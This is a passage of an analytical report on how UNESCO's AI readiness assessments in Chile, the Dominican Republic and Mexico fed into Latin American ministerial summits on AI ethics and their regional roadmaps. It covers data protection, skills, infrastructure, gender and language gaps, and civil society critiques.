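Chile, the Dominican Republic and Mexico all had data protection laws, but having a law did not guarantee much protection. Chile's dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of 60 proposed amendments. The Dominican law, from 2013, lets people have their data corrected or deleted, but it has no specialised authority to enforce it and does not require organisations to collect only the data they need. Mexico appeared to have the strongest protection, with separate laws for companies and public bodies and an autonomous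 institute, INAI, to enforce them. UNESCO listed the resilience of autonomous bodies among the country's strengths. Mexico's Congress voted to abolish INAI in November 2024, less than five months after the report's launch.

None of the three countries had a specific law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Chile and the Dominican Republic did not require organisations to tell people when an AI system was dealing with them, though Chileans could ask public bodies for this information under the transparency law. These gaps matter more for the Recommendation than a low patent score, because the Recommendation calls on governments to investigate and redress harm.

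Chile had 65 courses and programmes in AI and data science, including ten master's degrees and a doctorate. The Dominican Republic had 11 and no doctorate, and Guridi found no module on the ethics of AI in any of them. The gap in research was wider. Data from Chile's national AI centre, used in both reports, show 3,663 Chilean publications on AI between 2014 and 2023 and 68 Dominican ones, although Chile has less than twice as many people. Such counts are only comparable when they come from the same source. For 2012 to 2022, the OECD's count for Chile is more than three times the national centre's, because the two define AI research differently.

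Mexico had more graduates from computing master's programmes in 2022 than any other country in the region, and together with Brazil it held 95 percent of the region's AI patents. Yet the average Mexican had only 9.7 years of schooling, up from 7.5 two decades earlier, which suggests that a country can train many specialists while leaving most people poorly prepared to question a decision made by software.

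The reports contain much less evidence about which programmes work. One exception is Chile, whose budget office evaluated a scheme that gave schoolchildren laptops and found no evidence that it improved their marks, attendance or use of technology for studying. The Dominican report notes that several laws and policies, including those on data protection and open data, have not been evaluated.

**Computing infrastructure.** Chile had 15 data centres, 11 of them in Santiago. For the Dominican Republic, two commercial directories listed none and a third listed one. They evidently missed the Dominican state's own data centre, which needs at least $36 million of investment to meet a recognised industry standard, according to an Inter-American Development Bank estimate cited in Guridi's report. The nearest centres outside the country were in Puerto Rico, about 380 kilometres away. The speeds in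 the table may not be comparable, because those for Chile and Mexico are for fixed broadband and the Dominican figure does not specify a type of connection.

National averages also hide the gap between urban and rural areas. In 2022, 69.5 percent of urban Chileans had access to high-speed fixed networks, compared with 10.1 percent of rural Chileans. This gap is far wider than the one in basic internet access, and it matters more for anyone who wants to build or run AI systems outside a city.

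The gender gap in science and technology seems to start with what students expect to do rather than their ability, and it then appears in what they study. In the OECD's school tests, Chilean boys scored 445 in science and girls 442, while Dominican girls beat boys by nine points. In Mexico, however, 27 percent of girls with top results in science or mathematics expected to work in science or engineering, compared with 43 percent of boys. In the Chilean labour market data that UNESCO uses, AI specialists make up 0.93 percent of men and 0.43 percent of women. Guridi therefore recommends female role models, positive discrimination and incentives through public purchasing, as well as training.

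The gap in internet use depends on how it is measured. One source in Mexico's report shows almost no gap, but UNESCO notes that it counts anyone who has been online even once in the past three months. Another source shows a gap of 20.8 percentage points and ranks the country 77th of 100 for equal access.

**Indigenous languages.** Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages. Most have few speakers and little presence online, so there is hardly any text for AI systems to learn from. The national language institute has worked with Google on an app that includes Maya and Tepehua. UNESCO warns that companies could use indigenous art and languages to train AI without benefiting the communities they come from. Chile had no public training data in its indigenous languages and no policy on the subject, though the Internet Society was developing a project.

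OGTIC told Guridi that the question did not apply to the Dominican Republic because the country has no indigenous languages. But Dominican Spanish posed a related problem. A Dominican who asks for a *papel de buena conducta* ("good conduct paper") wants a certificate showing no criminal record, and a system trained on other kinds of Spanish might not recognize the phrase. The government planned to collect local speech through kiosks in public places and use it to build its own model.

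## How the assessments fed into the ministerial summits

Chile, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, which had all begun their RAM consultations by July 2023, later hosted the three ministerial summits, where the other countries discussed the RAM. Each has also led the Working Group that governments set up at the first summit.

### Santiago, October 2023

Twenty countries, from Brazil and Mexico to Saint Lucia and Suriname, signed the Santiago declaration, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). They promised to consider UNESCO's Recommendation and its two tools, the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment, when drawing up AI policies and strategies. A government could keep that promise by considering the RAM and deciding not to use it. The signatories set no deadline for assessments and did not agree to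 report on them.

The countries agreed to start examining whether they needed new laws on AI. They also created the Working Group, hoping to eventually form an intergovernmental council like the one CAF had announced in 2022. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country agreed to name an official as its point of contact.

Governments at the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe thanked UNESCO and CAF for technical and financial support in holding the meeting. They agreed to consider asking the two organisations to keep supporting the Working Group for two years, but did not mention paying for national assessments.

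The governments that met in Santiago also had a diplomatic aim. Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, said the United Nations would present a proposal on governing AI by December, and that it would be historic for the region to arrive as a bloc. In their declaration, the governments complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in international forums on technology policy. They wanted people in the region to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data and low-value annotation. They also called for more evidence on how AI affects society. The RAM can supply only some of this evidence because it measures preparedness.

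### Cartagena, August 2024

Colombia held a separate ministerial summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. MinTIC, its technology ministry, wanted a declaration setting out a roadmap for the region's countries to share good practice and respond together to the risks of AI. This could easily have competed with the regional roadmap that the Working Group was already preparing for Montevideo. In MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), however, the governments recognised the importance of the Santiago process and expected to consolidate the work in Montevideo two months later.

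They also recognised the value of standardised diagnoses and gave two examples, the RAM and the AI Readiness Assessment (AIRA) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's assessments in Colombia and Paraguay go by a similar name, AILA. In Cartagena, UNESCO's method was therefore one option among several. Having several options is reasonable for a single government choosing a tool, but it makes a regional picture harder to assemble because results from different questionnaires cannot simply be added together.

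The declaration lists 17 participating countries, while CAF counted officials from 15 countries and 22 ministers among 300 guests. Fourteen of the 17 had signed in Santiago, and Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. Mexico, El Salvador, Venezuela and three Caribbean states had signed in Santiago but were not listed this time. Cuba entered a reservation to a paragraph thanking international organisations, saying that some of them did not represent every country in the region. The organisations thanked included CAF, the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, but Cuba did not single out any of them.

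### Montevideo, October 2024

The RAM featured much more prominently at the second summit, which UNESCO, CAF and Agesic organised in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October. CAF's programme, *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a 75-minute panel on the method with officials from Argentina, Colombia, Jamaica, Mexico and Paraguay, and Vilas Dhar, president of the McGovern Foundation, which had funded Chile's assessment. None of the scheduled speakers on the panel came from CAF.

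Carolina Aguerre then had 15 minutes to present Uruguay's assessment, so its findings evidently existed by that point. CAF and UNESCO had 10 minutes to present a "second phase" of their alliance. The programme includes no budget or list of countries for this phase.

In the preamble to the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the governments called the RAM useful for diagnosing countries' progress in applying the Recommendation. They also recorded "the interest to proceed in all countries" of the region to reach a regional diagnosis. This went well beyond Santiago but was still an expression of interest. The RAM does not appear in the decisions that follow the preamble, and no government committed to completing an assessment by a given date.

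The same preamble praised CAF's practical guide for policymakers, by then titled *Design of public policies on artificial intelligence*.

CAF's financial role became slightly firmer in the Montevideo declaration. The governments thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as the Working Group's technical secretary, and referred to their "commitment to provide technical and financial assistance" for carrying out a new regional Roadmap. In Santiago, governments had only agreed to consider asking for help. The declaration gives no amount, and the commitment covers the Roadmap, not the cost of national assessments.

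The text no longer mentioned the intergovernmental council. Governments instead confirmed the Working Group as a space for permanent dialogue and asked it to write its own terms of reference, which it still lacked a year after its creation. Uruguay took over the leadership from Chile. Governments decided to hold the summit every year so that ministers could follow up on the Roadmap.

Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reports that 20 countries attended, whereas the figure of 20 for Santiago counts signatures. The declaration does not name the countries that attended.

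### The first Roadmap

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five areas and eleven products. Countries were to finish ten of the products within 12 months, but they expected the eleventh, a set of recommendations on data governance, to take longer.

The table pairs each product with any output on a similar subject in the next Roadmap (2026–2027). The list of later outputs comes from an OECD summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), and may be incomplete.

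| Area | Product planned in 2024 | Related output named for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Map of AI rules and governance models in the region | None |
| Governance and regulation | Method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance | None |
| Governance and regulation | Coordination on AI and disinformation | Regional group of specialists; rapid-response playbook |
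| Skills and the future of work | Framework for AI literacy | None |
| Skills and the future of work | Workshops for government leaders | None |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchange of experience and a guide on gender in public policy | Open online course on gender and AI |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Study of racism and discrimination in public security | None |
| Environment | Guide to using AI for disaster risk and conservation | None |
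| Environment | Study of AI's environmental risks | None |
| Infrastructure | Study of demand for high-performance computing | Studies and workshops on infrastructure |
| Infrastructure | Recommendations on data governance for training algorithms | Regional data infrastructure standard; work on data sandboxes (controlled settings for testing uses of data) |

At the 2026 summit, governments welcomed the results of the first Roadmap and said it had allowed progress on regional instruments for governing AI. But the OECD's summary does not identify any finished product, so it does not show which of the eleven countries completed their assessments, or when. The overlaps in the table are also ambiguous, since a course on gender might build on a finished guide or replace one that never appeared.

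The first Roadmap mentions the RAM under one of its products, a method for designing regulation. As part of that product, countries planned annual reports on the region's progress in using tools such as the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment. These reports could show which governments had finished an assessment and which had acted on one. The Working Group was also to check progress on all the products twice a year.

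The Roadmap cites no country's RAM report, even though Chile's and Mexico's were already out and covered infrastructure and skills. It cites the Latin American AI index on the lack of computing centres and an OECD estimate that more than a quarter of jobs in the region were at risk of automation. Officials who had worked on the assessments may still have brought the findings into the discussion. Several products match gaps that the country reports had found, including those in regulation, computing and women's participation, but these are also common subjects in AI policy.

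Governments and the Working Group were to lead the work, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF. National contacts had chosen the products through consultation, considering whether each was feasible and whether technical assistance was available. These criteria were sensible for a 12-month plan, and they also gave UNESCO and CAF some influence over the agenda, since a product they could not support was less likely to be chosen.

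### Santo Domingo, June 2026

The third summit was planned for 2 and 3 October 2025, a year after Montevideo and about when most of the Roadmap's products were due. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) still gave those dates on 15 September 2025. Ministers met on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than 20 months after the previous summit, and so missed the first annual review they had promised. No public explanation for the postponement is known.

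Fernández (2026) reported in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* that more than 20 countries took part. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) gives the number of countries that agreed to the plan as 20 in one place and more than 20 in another.

The governments approved a Roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas and another 12-month horizon, describing it as a move from planning to implementation. They also made the Working Group a permanent body to coordinate the work, monitor the Roadmap and update its outputs. They again declared that the summits would be annual. The Dominican Republic took over the group's presidency for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

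The Dominican government also used the occasion to announce that it planned to approve by decree, within days, an ethics code for developing, buying and using AI in the public sector. If enforced, the code would affect the country's ministries more directly than a regional study would.

UNESCO and CAF supported the summit, but the OECD's summary does not give a sum of money or mention the RAM. The region had moved some way towards the coverage ministers had wanted in Montevideo. *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a civil society position paper from Globethics, cites an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation. According to the index, eight more places had published RAM reports since April 2025: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic,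 Mexico and Uruguay had already completed theirs.

Adding El Salvador and Guatemala, which are not on that list, brings the total to 16. Fifteen of these are among the region's 33 countries, and the other is Curaçao, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The Montevideo declaration can account for only a limited part of the increase, because many of these assessments, including Paraguay's, had begun before the ministers endorsed the method.

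### Objections to the regional process

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the 2026 agreement's focus on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing. By sovereignty he meant using knowledge generated by and for the region. Governments had used the word in Montevideo, where they described the first Roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty".

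Lecumberry's objection is more persuasive as a complaint about computing capacity and research than about the drafting, because what governments fund matters more than a missing word. The Montevideo declaration contained the word, but the infrastructure part of the Roadmap consisted of a study and recommendations, neither of which would give a university access to a powerful computer. The new Roadmap apparently omits the word but includes a data infrastructure standard.

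Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, raised a practical difficulty with the disinformation plans, saying that no mathematical method can separate true from false information produced by generative AI. The new group of specialists can still monitor false stories and prepare governments to respond. Benotti also wanted regional coordination on work, because AI was making it harder for graduates to get junior technology jobs and putting more pressure on experienced staff. Work is one of the Roadmap's five areas, but none of the outputs in the OECD's summary deals directly with jobs.

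Civil society groups made broader demands in Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Thirty organisations from ten countries, along with regional and international groups, contributed through a survey, an online meeting and a session in Santo Domingo the day before the ministers met. Eighteen organisations, including Chile's national AI centre, endorsed the final version. According to the paper, UNESCO co-organised the Santo Domingo session with the Dominican government's support, so the criticism came from people the organisers had invited.

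The paper was addressed to a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, and its contributors counted the three regional declarations among Latin America's strengths. But they asked governments to go beyond consultation and make the participation of civil society and universities a binding condition of AI governance, with protection against reprisals and the power to request independent audits where there are serious risks. They also wanted public registers of the AI systems that states use, which would fill a gap in the RAM questionnaire.

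The contributors proposed four lines of work on sovereignty whose progress others could measure: regional computing infrastructure, independent auditing, training and keeping specialists, and using the RAM as a common diagnosis. They urged countries that had not done an assessment to do one, and the rest to publish their results and act on the recommendations. Civil society and universities would lead a follow-up mechanism with governments, which would use public indicators and report before the next ministerial summit. Under the 2024 arrangements, the Working Group checked its own members' progress.

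Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator was "how many countries manage to translate these commitments into concrete public policies". By that measure, the first Roadmap's studies, guides and workshops would not be enough by themselves. Counting policies is better than counting documents, but a simple count would overstate the process's influence, because governments also legislate for their own reasons, as in Chile. To measure that influence fairly, UNESCO would have to compare each country report's recommendations with what the government did afterwards, and look for evidence that the report had made a difference.
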